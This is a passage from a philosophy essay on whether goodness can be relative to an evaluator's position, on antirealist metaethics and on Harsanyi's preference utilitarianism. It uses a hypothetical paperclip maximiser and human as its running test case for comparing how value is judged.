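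Sen might answer that Jones sees his own son's broken leg while Smith sees the broken leg of someone else's son. Regan replies that these are two descriptions of one leg, unlike the views of Everest from the south and the east, which differ in more than description. Each man might instead be evaluating what the accident does to his own relationships, which would give them different things to evaluate. But Jones would then have to love the boy essentially as "my son" and not as Tommy, which Regan finds unacceptable.

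Regan's objections show that the mountain example is a poor explanation of how goodness could depend on position, and that Sen would need a better one. Regan does not claim to have shown that goodness from a point of view is incoherent.

### Moore's charge against the egoist

Ethical egoism, the theory that each person ought to pursue their own good, is evaluator-relative, because under it V(i, x) depends only on how well i fares. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore took egoists to think that each person's happiness is the sole good, and argued that they contradict themselves, because many different things cannot each be the only good thing. Williams denied the contradiction, and Regan agrees with him. An egoist can say that Jones ought to pursue Jones's happiness and that Smith ought to pursue Smith's without calling either the sole good.

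But Regan thinks Moore was close to a real problem. Consequentialists want to explain why acts are right by the goodness of their consequences. Egoists can state their theory consistently, but Regan argues that neither they nor defenders of any other evaluator-relative theory can explain right action in this way. He supports this by considering what "good from Jones's point of view" could mean.

This view might entitle Jones to say that an outcome is good, with no implied "from my point of view". Suppose that Smith has helped John when he could have helped Tommy. Jones must then say that Smith acted rightly but produced the worse outcome. He can explain why Smith's act was right only by citing an evaluation of the outcome that he believes is mistaken. He cannot avoid this problem by using his own ranking for the results of his own acts and Smith's ranking for the results of Smith's, because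 one outcome may result from both their acts.

Jones's ranking might instead apply to an outcome only when he considers it as a result of his own acts. This removes the conflict between the two rankings. However, "good from Jones's point of view" now means only "what Jones ought to bring about", so an outcome's goodness from his point of view cannot be the reason he ought to bring it about.

Regan is confident that Sen meant something closer to the Everest case. On this reading, an outcome can be good from Jones's point of view whether or not anyone is deciding what to do, but no outcome is good except from some point of view. Regan imagines asking Jones why he acted for what was good from his own point of view rather than Smith's. "Because it's mine" is not enough. When Jones calls the broken leg terrible, he means it is terrible from the position of Tommy's father. He can say just as truly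 that it is not so bad from the position of someone who isn't Tommy's father. Jones is in fact Tommy's father, but neither judgement gives him a reason to act on that position. If he answers that the theory tells him to, the goodness of the consequences no longer explains why his act is right.

Sen replied in the same issue of the journal. Gilardone and Baujard quote his claim that a person "is not free to choose the position from which he should evaluate the states". If so, Jones does not have to justify choosing his own position over Smith's, because he never had the choice.

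This answer fits Macbeth and Othello well, but it leaves Regan's question open. Jones cannot stop being Tommy's father, yet he can work out what is best from Smith's position and act on that instead. Sen says Jones should evaluate from his own position, but Regan was asking why he should. Regan admits that this is his weakest argument. He claims only that a neutral theory explains right action more completely, because nobody has to ask whose point of view to act on. A neutral theorist still has to explain why anyone should promote the good at all.

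### Conflict between people who are both right

Regan also argues that relative theories work badly in practice. Suppose Jones can benefit either boy and asks Smith for advice. On a relative theory, Jones ought to benefit Tommy, but Smith ought to advise him to benefit John, because that advice would have the best consequences from Smith's position. So Smith ought to talk Jones into acting wrongly. On a neutral theory, Smith might also have to give insincere advice, for instance if he knew Jones would do the opposite of whatever he said, but he would then be trying to get Jones to do the right thing.

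The fathers can also face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a certain choice whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both make it. Suppose that each father can give 2 units of benefit to his own son or 3 to the other boy, and that they can neither influence each other nor make a binding agreement. With the weights used earlier, the results are:

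| Jones helps | Smith helps | Tommy's gain | John's gain | Value from Jones's position | Value from Smith's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy | John | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Tommy | Tommy | 5 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| John | John | 0 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| John | Tommy | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

Whatever Smith does, the result is 3 points better from Jones's position if Jones helps Tommy. Likewise, whatever Jones does, the result is 3 points better from Smith's position if Smith helps John. If both do as they ought, each scores 8 but could have scored 12. If the fathers had counted the boys equally, they would have given the larger benefits, and the outcome would have been better even by the relative functions.

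A theory of value can have unwelcome results and still be true. Regan therefore adds that it is implausible that different people ought to promote conflicting goods, and so implausible that such goods exist. A defender of relativity can deny the premise, since parents who favour their own children seem to be promoting conflicting goods. Regan concedes that the way to settle the matter is to say what is good and why, and that nobody had yet done so satisfactorily.

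The maximiser's conflict with the human would be far worse than a dispute between fathers. If A really were best from the maximiser's position and C really were better than A from the human's, both could know everything, act exactly as they should, and still fight over all the iron.

### Whether "good relative to" means anything

In 1993, James Dreier argued that many theories that seem to have nothing to do with consequences can be restated by giving each agent their own ranking of outcomes. A rule against lying, for example, becomes a ranking on which the agent's own lying is worse than lying by other people. Dreier concluded that whether a theory gives everyone the same aims matters more than whether it has a consequentialist form.

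In 2007 Mark Schroeder objected that "good relative to Jones" is a technical term with no ordinary meaning. It cannot mean "good for Jones", because the theory may require Jones to sacrifice his own happiness for Tommy's. It also cannot mean what Jones believes to be good, since he might be wrong. Schroeder thinks consequentialism is attractive because of the simple thought that it cannot be wrong to do what would have the best results. If we replace "best" with "best relative to the agent", and only the theory tells us what that means, we lose our reason for finding the thought attractive.

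Ordinary speech gives Schroeder some support. Suppose Jones's son Tommy and Smith's son John compete for one scholarship, and Tommy wins. Both fathers can agree that this is good for Tommy. But if Jones says it is good that Tommy won and Smith says it is bad, they seem to contradict each other. Pettit (2023), in *Reply to critics the birth of ethics*, defends an account of morality that would explain this. He imagines a community that develops a way to talk about what is desirable from all points of view, and he argues that our talk of moral desirability is equivalent to theirs. Considerations that restrict a benefit to some people at others' expense cannot make anything desirable in this sense, so Jones's wish for his own son to win would not count.

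Defenders of relative value have tried to define the technical term. Michael Smith argues that if we define goodness by what people ought to desire, as Sidgwick did, the definition already refers to a person who desires. If different people ought to desire different things, goodness is relative. Douglas Portmore ranks outcomes by how much reason the agent has to prefer them, and holds that our reasons for acting depend on our reasons for preferring. Schroeder's simple thought then becomes the still fairly attractive claim that it cannot be wrong to bring about what one has most reason to prefer.

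Regan had noticed this possibility. The closest he could come to understanding Sen was to suppose that Jones ought to care more than Smith about the broken leg, but he thought that was a different idea and did not pursue it. The idea does help answer the question Regan put to Jones, because if Jones's own reasons for preferring outcomes determine what he ought to do, he does not need a further reason for not acting on Smith's.

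But this explanation no longer needs the claim that the outcome is better from Jones's position. Regan points out that most parents who favour their own children would admit that a benefit to a neighbour's child is just as good, and would still feel entitled to favour their own.

Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, develops a similar thought using a case that the philosopher Peter Winch took from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. Captain Vere condemns an innocent man to death. Winch said he could not have done so himself, but that in a sense it was right for Vere. Thomas adapts the case so that two people agree about all the values at stake and still disagree about what they ought to do. Thomas thinks Sen's relativity belongs in the theory of practical reasoning, not the theory of value. If he is right, the maximiser and the human might have reasons to act differently, but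 A would be just as good or bad whichever of them was evaluating it.

### Whether wanting paperclips is a position

Even if goodness varies with position, A may not be good from the maximiser's position. In Sen's examples, a position is something like being a parent or having committed a murder. Sen asks whether a murderer and a bystander must view a murder as equally bad, supposing that they share the same substantive ethical values. Their positions explain why they may still view it differently, whereas the maximiser and the human do not share values in the first place.

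The most important fact about the maximiser's position, in Sen's sense, may be that the maximiser killed everyone to make A. Duncan's death is worse from the position of Macbeth, who killed him, than from a stranger's. By the same reasoning, A could be worse from the maximiser's position than from anyone else's.

Sen's definition leaves some room to argue about whether wanting paperclips is a feature of the maximiser's position. As Gilardone and Baujard report, he defined the features of a position as general conditions, "particularly non-mental", that can influence observation and can apply to different observers. Wanting paperclips looks like a mental condition, which is a reason to exclude it. But Sen also listed knowing a language and having particular concepts, which seem mental too, and Gilardone and Baujard remark that his definition risks being trivial or circular. They say that a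 positional judgement must take account of the individual's values and objectives, so the maximiser's ranking might seem to qualify. However, they also require objectivity and a "sense of otherness", which a ranking that counts only paperclips does not obviously involve.

Sen warns that if we include every mental tendency and personal peculiarity in a person's position, even plainly subjective views become objective from that position. Suppose a terrified man sees a rolled umbrella in someone's hand and takes it for a gun. His mistake is positionally objective if his position includes his terror, but not if his position is only that of someone looking at a rolled umbrella in good light.

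If an agent's position were defined by what it wants, W(p(i), x) would add nothing to the agent's preferences. A father who feels nothing for Tommy is still Tommy's father, so he can be wrong about how bad Tommy's broken leg is from his own position. But if wanting paperclips is the maximiser's position, the maximiser cannot be wrong to rank A first, and no other agent can be wrong about its final goals either. "Good from the maximiser's position" would then mean only "good according to the maximiser", and nobody disputes that A is good in that sense.

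Universalizability does not exclude such positions. "Promote what you most want" applies to both the maximiser and the human, just as "help your own child" applies to both fathers. But Regan thinks a point of view on the good ought to have more substance than satisfying one's own desires.

Thomas also tests whether judgements from a point of view can be objective by asking whether we can systematically convert them into judgements from other points of view. He thinks that judgements about colour pass, because they are stable across a class of judges, and that judgements about the private feel of an experience do not. The fathers' rankings pass easily, because we get Smith's function if we exchange t and j in Jones's. To turn the maximiser's ranking into the human's, we would have to exchange what they want as well as their names.

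The boundary between an evaluator's position and attitudes is not sharp, because some positions consist partly of attitudes. Being someone's friend involves caring about them, and a scientist may have devoted thirty years to a disease that few others study. If a cure can be better from that scientist's position than from a stranger's, someone could ask why making paperclips cannot be better from the position of an agent devoted to it. The natural reply is that curing a disease, unlike making paperclips, is worth caring about regardless of one's position. That reply depends on a standard of value that is not relative to position. Someone who rejects all such standards must look for the difference, if there is one, in what the scientist and the agent already value.

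## The view that we judge by our own values and need no others

Antirealists think we have only our own values to judge by. Every evaluation starts from some set of values, and if Street is right about reflection, we can test those values only against other values. The human who ranks C above A cares about people, friendship and enjoyment, and A contains none of them. For an antirealist, this fully explains why the human calls A worthless, and the human can do so without claiming that the maximiser has overlooked anything.

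The maximiser would not accept the verdict, but people condemn murderers whether or not the murderers agree that murder is wrong. Realism would not make the maximiser more cooperative, since the maximiser could accept that A is worthless and still want only paperclips. A realist could add that the maximiser was mistaken, but the human would still have to stop it by the same means.

We might also refuse to follow an independent standard if we found one. One reader of John Danaher's *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a series of blog posts on a paper by Street, imagines learning that the ideal morality consists of counting blades of grass. The reader would conclude that the two sides were talking about different things, and infers that morality must be tied in some way to the values people already hold. A realist can accept the example without accepting that inference. We would reject the news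 about grass because we have far better evidence that suffering matters than that counting grass does, just as we would reject a report that the Moon is made of cheese.

### Agents who make no mistake

Street's constructivism explains how an agent can be wrong about value if no independent standard exists. According to Greif's *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025), the theory holds that a fact X is a reason for an agent to do Y if the judgement that X is such a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. An agent can therefore go wrong by getting the facts wrong, or by holding a value that its other values count against.

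Street illustrates this with two simple organisms, one of which values only its own survival and the other only its own death. If each comes across a poisonous plant without knowing it is poisonous, the one that values survival has a reason not to eat it, and the one that values death has a reason to. Neither is mistaken in its basic value, because neither has any other value to test it against.

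Likewise, the maximiser can be wrong about how to make paperclips, for instance by melting down a machine it will need later, but its preference for A cannot clash with its other final goals because it has none. The human has many values and can be wrong in more ways, which raises a problem for the theory. Greif gives the example of Joe, who values long-term health and enjoys smoking. Whether Joe should give up smoking or give up on his health depends on which of these values he starts from. Street thinks we should start from the values a person holds most strongly, because those are most truly their own. Greif replies that someone who starts from a weaker value is still valuing, though perhaps badly, so Street needs a rule about how people ought to value, which her theory was supposed to do without.

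Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known example of an agent who seems mistaken about value itself. A man cares about pain and pleasure throughout his future, except on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs and doesn't think Tuesdays are special in any other way. Parfit thought he was plainly irrational. Street argued in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that if such an agent is coherent, he makes no mistake, and that he seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail.

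The philosopher Richard Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the case can be filled in several ways. In one version, the man starts to care as soon as Tuesday begins. On Monday he makes sure the operation will happen, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week, and what the Monday agent does looks more like cruelty to someone else than bad reasoning.

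Street also describes an agent, Indy, who remains indifferent to pain when Tuesday comes. Some bizarre evolutionary history has given Indy a mind that changes in regular cycles, and on Tuesdays he feels pain with the detachment of a monk walking on hot coals. Indy seems quite reasonable, but Chappell points out that he doesn't really care about Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it was Tuesday. He has the ordinary preference that any pain he feels come when it won't make him suffer.

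Chappell therefore proposes an agent whose mind works the same way every day and whose preference is about Tuesday as such. If this agent mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain is as agonising for him as ever. Suppose we offer him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, when we will, if necessary, have brainwashed him into thinking it is Wednesday. If he is indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays, he chooses the intense suffering. Chappell then offers Indy the same choice. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer looks reasonable.

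This removes most of the support that Street got from Indy. She can still say that Chappell's agent is coherent and makes no mistake, but that agent chooses agony because of a date. Chappell concludes that the choice seems as irrational as ever. This is an intuition, and Street can explain it by saying that we are judging the man by our concern for our own futures, which he doesn't share. The example shows how much an antirealist has to accept, but it doesn't refute someone willing to accept it.

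This is harder to accept about an agent who hurts other people. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, whose beliefs and values fit together perfectly and who wants above all to make others suffer. Antirealists who follow Kant deny that such an agent could exist, because they think anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to certain moral values. Street, who follows Hume, thinks he could exist and would have reason to torture. Realists can agree that he could exist and hold that he would still be wrong.

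Danaher lists four things Street says to make her view easier to accept. First, hardly any actual human being could be as coherent as this Caligula. Second, if we imagined him in full detail, his reasons would probably seem less strange. Third, his reasons are not ours, so we can still condemn him. Fourth, we would be entitled to stop him. The second point is the least convincing, since understanding why he enjoys torture does not help his victims. The last two matter most, because they separate what Caligula has reason to do from what everyone else has reason to think of him and do about him.

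Street's 2009 paper also suggests that moral reasons may not be the same as reasons overall. A reader called Angra Mainyu takes this up in the comments on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), a blog post that recommends Street's theory. Angra Mainyu finds it implausible that Caligula, or aliens that hunted humans for sport, could be morally good under any set of attitudes. If so, a constructivist may have to say that moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes are, but do not give everyone reasons. Caligula would then be wicked but have no reason to reform. Exapologist replies that our basic evaluative judgements could have been different, and that we have them because "that's just how we're made". Given those judgements, exapologist says, members of our species do have weighty moral reasons.

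### What "A is bad" could mean

Schwartz and Velasco (2019) complain that constructivists have not said clearly what words such as "wrong" and "ought" mean. Antirealists in general can interpret "A is bad" in at least three ways, and whether a human who says it contradicts a maximiser who says "A is good" depends on the interpretation.

"Bad" may refer to the speaker's values, much as "my" refers to the speaker. The human's remark then means that A goes against the human's values, and the maximiser's remark means that A fits the maximiser's values. This would explain why the human's verdict moves the human but not the maximiser. However, Moore's objection from disagreement applies, because both remarks are true and so the two speakers do not contradict each other. The account also makes goodness too easy to change. If someone drugged the human into loving paperclips, the human could truthfully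 say that A was good.

"Bad" may instead refer to the values that human beings have, whoever is speaking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, defends a view of this kind. In his 2008 parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a species cares above all about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its leader Biko makes a heap of 91 pebbles and declares it correct, and his followers make many more. Centuries later, the best-educated pebble-sorters realize that 91 is incorrect and scatter all the heaps of that size, even Biko's original, with some regret because a few are works of art.

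The pebble-sorters never state their rule, but the reader can work out that a heap is correct if its number is prime. Since 91 is 7 × 13, Biko was wrong, and his followers' approval did not make him right. A human can see this as clearly as any pebble-sorter and still have no wish to scatter the heap. A commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* made this point to another reader, who could tell that 8 is incorrect, by asking whether they would now devote their life to making prime heaps.

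Yudkowsky thinks that "good" works for us roughly as "correct" works for the pebble-sorters. Let H(x) be outcome x's score under the values humans actually have. "A is bad" then means that H(A) is low, even when we are talking about a universe where nobody has those values. The drugged human who says "A is good" in the old sense of the words is saying something false. So is a maximiser that says it in English, and it then contradicts a human who says "A is bad". But the maximiser doesn't need to say it. It can agree that A is bad, as we can agree that 91 is incorrect, and go on making paperclips. If it has its own word, such as "clippy", for whatever contains a lot of paperclips, the human should agree that A is extremely clippy.

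In *Response to nostalgebraist*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, similarly defines "good" as a cluster of things that probably includes friendship, beauty, justice and the elimination of suffering. He says he chose those examples, and not four very different ones, because he is a human talking to other humans. He rejects a definition on which something is good only if it would motivate every intelligent being on reflection, because he thinks nothing in the universe would meet it.

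Fixing the meaning of "good" in this way also lets an antirealist make claims that sound realist. In "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow" (2008), Yudkowsky asks how natural selection, which is mindless and often cruel, could have produced creatures capable of love. He treats this as a question about causes, which need not be loving themselves. On his account, love is good because of what love is and what "good" means, so it would still be good if natural selection had some other tendency, or if paperclip maximisers replaced everyone who felt it.

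It is hard to say whose values determine H. They cannot be those of just any human, since Caligula was human. If H represents what most people value, someone with unusual moral views is wrong by definition, even if they have thought harder than everyone else. If each person has their own H, people who differ in their basic values mean different things by "good", as the human and the maximiser do. This matters less if people's values would converge on reflection, but Yudkowsky cannot simply assume that they would.

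A third possibility is Stevenson's view that "A is bad" expresses an attitude. The human and the maximiser then disagree like two people when one wants the window open and the other wants it shut. Later philosophers such as Gibbard and Simon Blackburn have tried to explain more of what people ordinarily say about morality. On their approach, someone who says that A would be bad even if they came to like it is expressing their present opposition to A, even in the case where they like it. When the human calls the maximiser's claim false, the human is rejecting the attitude behind it. So the two do contradict each other, but the maximiser can call the human's claim false in the same sense, and no further fact settles which of them is right.

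Geach raised a well-known problem for this approach. Someone who says "if A is bad, then it was wrong to build the maximiser" has not expressed opposition to A. Yet that sentence and "A is bad" together imply that it was wrong to build the maximiser, so "bad" ought to mean the same thing in both sentences. Philosophers who think that moral claims express attitudes have to explain what "bad" means in the "if" clause, and they still disagree about how.

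### Values that approve of themselves

Whichever meaning an antirealist chooses, the human judges A by human values, and then judges those values by the same values. The maximiser can do the same with its own values. If human values are good because they meet their own standard, the maximiser's values seem just as good.

The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he thought it was terribly unlikely, and so terribly lucky, that the universe produced human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that this was a "moral miracle" that wasn't really a miracle. When we call evolution's winding path to human values fortunate, we are judging it by the values it led to.

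Any creature that approves of its own values would call its origins fortunate. A maximiser could feel just as lucky about its programmer's blunder, so our calling our own origins fortunate is no evidence that our values are better by a standard the maximiser shares. Yudkowsky can accept this, because by "fortunate" he means fortunate according to human values, and he doesn't claim that anything else supports those values.

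People do not fully approve of their own values. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that evolution has left people most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate, and thought that most of the others would rather be rid of this tendency. The maximiser has only one goal, so it has no other value that could give it a reason to object to that goal. If self-approval were a mark of good values, the maximiser's values would be better than ours. An antirealist should therefore not offer self-approval as evidence that our values are good.

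Circular reasoning is a serious fault when people try to show that their beliefs match something independent of them, as realists claim their moral beliefs do. It is less serious for the antirealist, who claims only that A is bad by human values. A human can establish that by looking at A and at what humans care about. But the antirealist can't give a reason to prefer human values to the maximiser's without relying on one or the other.

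Antirealism might undermine itself in another way. Danaher considers a realist, such as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judges that he has a reason to do something and that he would have this reason even if all his other judgements counted against it. If this judgement fits everything else he thinks, a constructivist seems forced to call it true, although it contradicts constructivism. Street answers that the judgement would not survive scrutiny. Dworkin can ask where his values came from, and her Darwinian argument should then persuade him that realism cannot explain how he could know about value.

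Her answer works only if everyone has reason to accept that argument. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* objects that Street cannot consistently hold that constructivism is true from every point of view, because she is also a constructivist about reasons for belief. On her own theory, it seems, an agent with odd enough standards of evidence could have no reason to believe constructivism. An antirealist could avoid this problem by claiming only that people with our standards of evidence have good reason to reject realism.

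### Taking sides

Bernard Williams argued that preferring our own kind needs no support from outside human life. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, he said that human beings matter more to us than other creatures do, and we need not think they matter more to the universe. He considered the idea of being important to the universe a leftover from older worldviews. He also imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who understand us well and conclude that it would be better to remove us. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", though some humans might find the aliens' arguments convincing.

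Peter Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts, where it makes doubt look like treason. Williams does show that we can care about people without first proving that the universe cares about them. But a racist can also appeal to loyalty to a side, so we cannot use loyalty alone to decide which loyalties to keep. An antirealist can reject the racist's loyalty by appealing to other things people value, such as sympathy and fairness, though those values may also weaken the case for favouring humans over other creatures that suffer.

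The blogger nostalgebraist finds this attitude bleak. He compares people who fear that AI will replace human values to a soldier who admits he would be waving another flag if he had been born elsewhere, but still kills for the one he has. The soldier has no argument to offer the enemy and can only shoot. He thinks there is no reason his side should win, and wishes he could give up the fight.

Byrnes accepts most of the description. He says that if he had been born a sadistic sociopath, he would value causing pain. Since he wasn't, he values its absence, and he will keep opposing sadists even though he can't prove them wrong. But he doesn't see why the soldier would want to give up the things he cares about most. That seems right for anyone who just cares about other people's pain, since learning where the concern came from doesn't remove it. It is less clear for someone who also wanted their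 values to be more than an accident of birth, because that person has lost something even if they keep fighting.

The soldier's remark that there is "no reason" for his cause is also ambiguous. He has no reason that would move an enemy who shares none of his values, but he may still have plenty of reasons of his own, such as what would happen to his family if he lost.

C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that people with no common standard could only impose their wills on each other, and that without belief in objective value there could be no "rule which is not tyranny". He imagined a future generation of "conditioners" who have learned to decide what all later generations will value. Lewis himself believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao. In his example, a Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches this to his son, passes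 on a value he thinks binds them both, as old birds teach young birds to fly. A father who teaches it only because it is useful treats his son as a poultry-keeper treats chickens.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who leans towards antirealism, replies that even if this were true, it would give us a reason to hope that objective value exists but would not show that it does. He still thinks Lewis has found a real difficulty. We can help a paperclip maximiser discover what its own values imply. But if we want it to care about happiness instead, there may be nothing in its present values to appeal to, and changing its mind starts to look like repairing a machine. A realist can describe the same conversation as two minds looking for the truth.

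Carlsmith answers that antirealists can still care how they influence others. Suppose that a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips, and that someone diverts it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. Even if that person knew exactly what Bob would choose, Bob is not a slave, because he still makes the choices and nobody has forced him. Breaking into Alice's house while she slept and altering her brain until she was like Bob would be quite different. Carlsmith would be happy for someone with alien values to try to persuade him with thought experiments, but not to adjust his neurons directly. He adds that realists need the same distinction, because the existence of true values would not make it acceptable to brainwash everyone into holding them.

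Lewis also argued that the conditioners could not use their sense of duty to decide whether to preserve the sense of duty, since it would be on trial and "cannot also be the judge". Carlsmith imagines that we could make ourselves love rocks and cruelty instead of joy. We could refuse because we love joy and the world would end up with less of it. Lewis would object that we were relying on our love of joy to decide whether to keep it. Carlsmith agrees, but sees no confusion in this unless we also believe that we have consulted something beyond ourselves.

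None of this requires us to leave every maximiser alone. Carlsmith considers a Nazi who is about to kill five children and can only be stopped with a dart that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks using the dart is permissible because the man is about to commit murder, not because his values differ from ours. He would take a very different view of using it on a law-abiding woman who likes paperclips and stacks boxes of them in her backyard. The maximiser that killed everyone to make A is like the Nazi. The maximiser in B is more like the woman if it keeps to its few factories, and people who judge it by human values may conclude that they should let it have its paperclips.

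## The view that impartiality means counting every agent's values

If people judge the maximiser only by their own values, it gets its few factories in B because humans happen to be willing to allow it. Preference utilitarians think it may have a claim that doesn't depend on human goodwill. They hold that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone concerned, and that a preference counts equally whoever has it. The maximiser's approval is then a reason in favour of A, but it has to be weighed against what humans want.

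On this view, an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether paperclips are worth having, as Moore would, or treat their own indifference to paperclips as final. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, imagines Peter, who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history because it attracts him more. An observer might rightly tell Peter that he has misjudged his abilities or job prospects. But if the observer says that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, and Peter has no wish to choose on that basis, Harsanyi cannot see what argument would show that he should. He also thinks that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures that did not want company. By the same reasoning, a human who told the maximiser that friendship matters more than paperclips would only be reporting a human preference.

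Harsanyi counts only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew and used all the relevant facts. A patient who asks for a useless drug because he thinks it will cure his pneumonia has an informed preference for the drug that works. Harsanyi also leaves out compulsions such as constant hand-washing, because they go against what the person really wants. Neither restriction affects the maximiser's preference for A, because that preference doesn't depend on a false belief or conflict with anything else the maximiser wants.

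### From an impartial judge to everyone's preferences

An older approach relies on a single judge. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that we should judge our conduct as a fair and impartial spectator would. The spectator imagines being in each person's situation and considers how far he can share that person's feelings. Smith noticed that unusual attachments are hard to share. Nobody else can share a lover's passion, which seems out of proportion to its object, though anyone can share the lover's hope of happiness and fear of disappointment. Similarly, a spectator might feel sorry for a paperclip maximiser that fails, without valuing paperclips.

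Firth's ideal observer has the same limitation. The observer must be informed, disinterested, consistent and otherwise "normal", by which Firth presumably meant a normal human. A normal paperclip maximiser with the same information and consistency might approve of A, so we would have to choose what kind of agent the judge is before we could get a verdict.

R. M. Hare's solution was to have the judge take on everyone's preferences. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that anyone who says an act ought to be done is prescribing it for every similar case, including those in which they occupy someone else's position and have that person's preferences. If I say we ought to melt down Smith's house for paperclips, I have to accept this for the case in which I am Smith and want what he wants. Hare thought I could not fully understand Smith's preference without coming to have an equally strong preference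 about what should happen to me if I were him. Once I have done this for everyone affected, the conflict is among my own preferences, and I should settle it according to their strength. Hare did not think moral judgements describe facts, so antirealists can use this argument too.

Peter Singer, a student of Hare's, started from the principle that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. He used it to argue that an animal's interests do not count for less just because the animal isn't human, and the principle would also protect a machine with interests. Singer later favoured hedonism, but his *Practical Ethics* (1979) is still one of the best-known defences of preference utilitarianism.

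### Harsanyi's theorem

Hare and Singer tell us to weigh preferences by their strength, but they do not show that we should add them up. Harsanyi offered a proof of this in 1955. The proof concerns a fixed population and a ranking of gambles as better or worse overall, as Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. We can apply it to the four futures if the maximiser and the human in the table both exist when the choice is made, even though some of the futures contain neither of them.

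Harsanyi makes three assumptions. Each individual's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function represents it. The overall ranking satisfies the same axioms. And if nobody ranks one gamble below another, it is at least as good overall, and strictly better if somebody ranks it higher. This last assumption is a version of the Pareto condition. It follows that the overall value of an outcome x is

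V(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utility functions and every weight w is greater than 0. (We can also add a constant, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

The Pareto condition settles most of the comparisons between the four futures. B is better than C, and A is better than D, because in each case the maximiser prefers the first and the human is indifferent. C is better than D, because the human prefers it and the maximiser is indifferent. The condition does not settle whether A is better than B or C.

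We can see why these modest assumptions lead to a sum by considering a compromise, E, which has a utility of 0.5 for each agent. A fair coin toss between A and C also has an expected utility of 0.5 for each. Both agents are therefore indifferent between E and the coin toss, so the two options are equally good by the Pareto condition. The overall ranking also obeys expected utility theory, so the value of the coin toss is halfway between the values of A and C. The value of E must then be halfway between them as well, and we cannot give E extra credit for treating the agents more equally than A or C does.

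Anyone who thinks a fair compromise is better than a coin toss with one loser has to reject one of the assumptions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if they accept expected utility as the right way to evaluate gambles, they must give up the Pareto condition for gambles. Other critics reject the condition even for outcomes without risk. They think one outcome could be worse than another even if everyone is indifferent between the two, because it violates somebody's rights or, as Moore would say, because it is ugly.

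### Why the theorem does not supply the weights

If the human has a weight of 1 and the maximiser has a weight of w, the value of A is w, the value of B is 1 + 0.05w, and the value of C is 1. A beats C if w is more than 1, and beats B if w is more than 1/0.95, or about 1.053. Harsanyi's assumptions require only that w be positive, so they are compatible with either A or B being best.

Harsanyi sometimes wrote as if he had proved that everyone counts equally, because we can always write his result as an unweighted sum. But we can do this only by choosing units that absorb the weights. Giving the maximiser's utilities a weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling them all and adding them unweighted, and we are free to double them because each agent's unit is arbitrary. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

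Harsanyi had another argument, in which the weights look equal from the start. In it, you choose a future without knowing who you are, with an equal chance of being the maximiser or the human. If you maximise expected utility, you will choose the future with the highest average utility. John Rawls used a similar device but thought people would choose whatever was best for the worst-off. If both agents' zeros stand for the same level, Rawls's rule selects B, the only future that gives each of them more than 0. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (1975), Harsanyi replied that the rule leads to absurd decisions, such as turning down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

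Whichever rule we use, we have to compare being the maximiser in A with being the human in C. Harsanyi thinks we can make such comparisons through empathy. We imagine being in each individual's situation with that individual's attitudes, and set our own aside as far as we can, just as a historian with strong political views can try to write fairly about the past. He expects different people to reach similar conclusions this way most of the time. That is plausible for human beings because, as he observes, they have much the same basic desires. The maximiser shares hardly any of those desires, and if it feels nothing, it has no experience for us to imagine.

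### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection. Harsanyi's sum uses utilities derived from choices between gambles, but a utilitarian wants to add up welfare. Even if utility and welfare rank an agent's outcomes in the same order, the gaps between outcomes may differ.

Suppose that the maximiser's welfare is the square root of its utility. Its welfare is still 1 in A and 0 in C and D, but in B it is about 0.22 instead of 0.05. The order is the same, but a few factories now do the maximiser over four times as much good. This can change which future has the highest total.

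Harsanyi replied that if everyone agrees we should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare only disguises the fact that we are utilitarians. Greaves, who calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", thinks he missed Sen's point but was right anyway. She argues that earlier utilitarians had no exact quantity in mind when they talked about welfare. They could say that one life was better than another, but their notion of welfare was not precise enough to determine whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed a way to make the quantity exact, so he could not have confused it with some other exact quantity.

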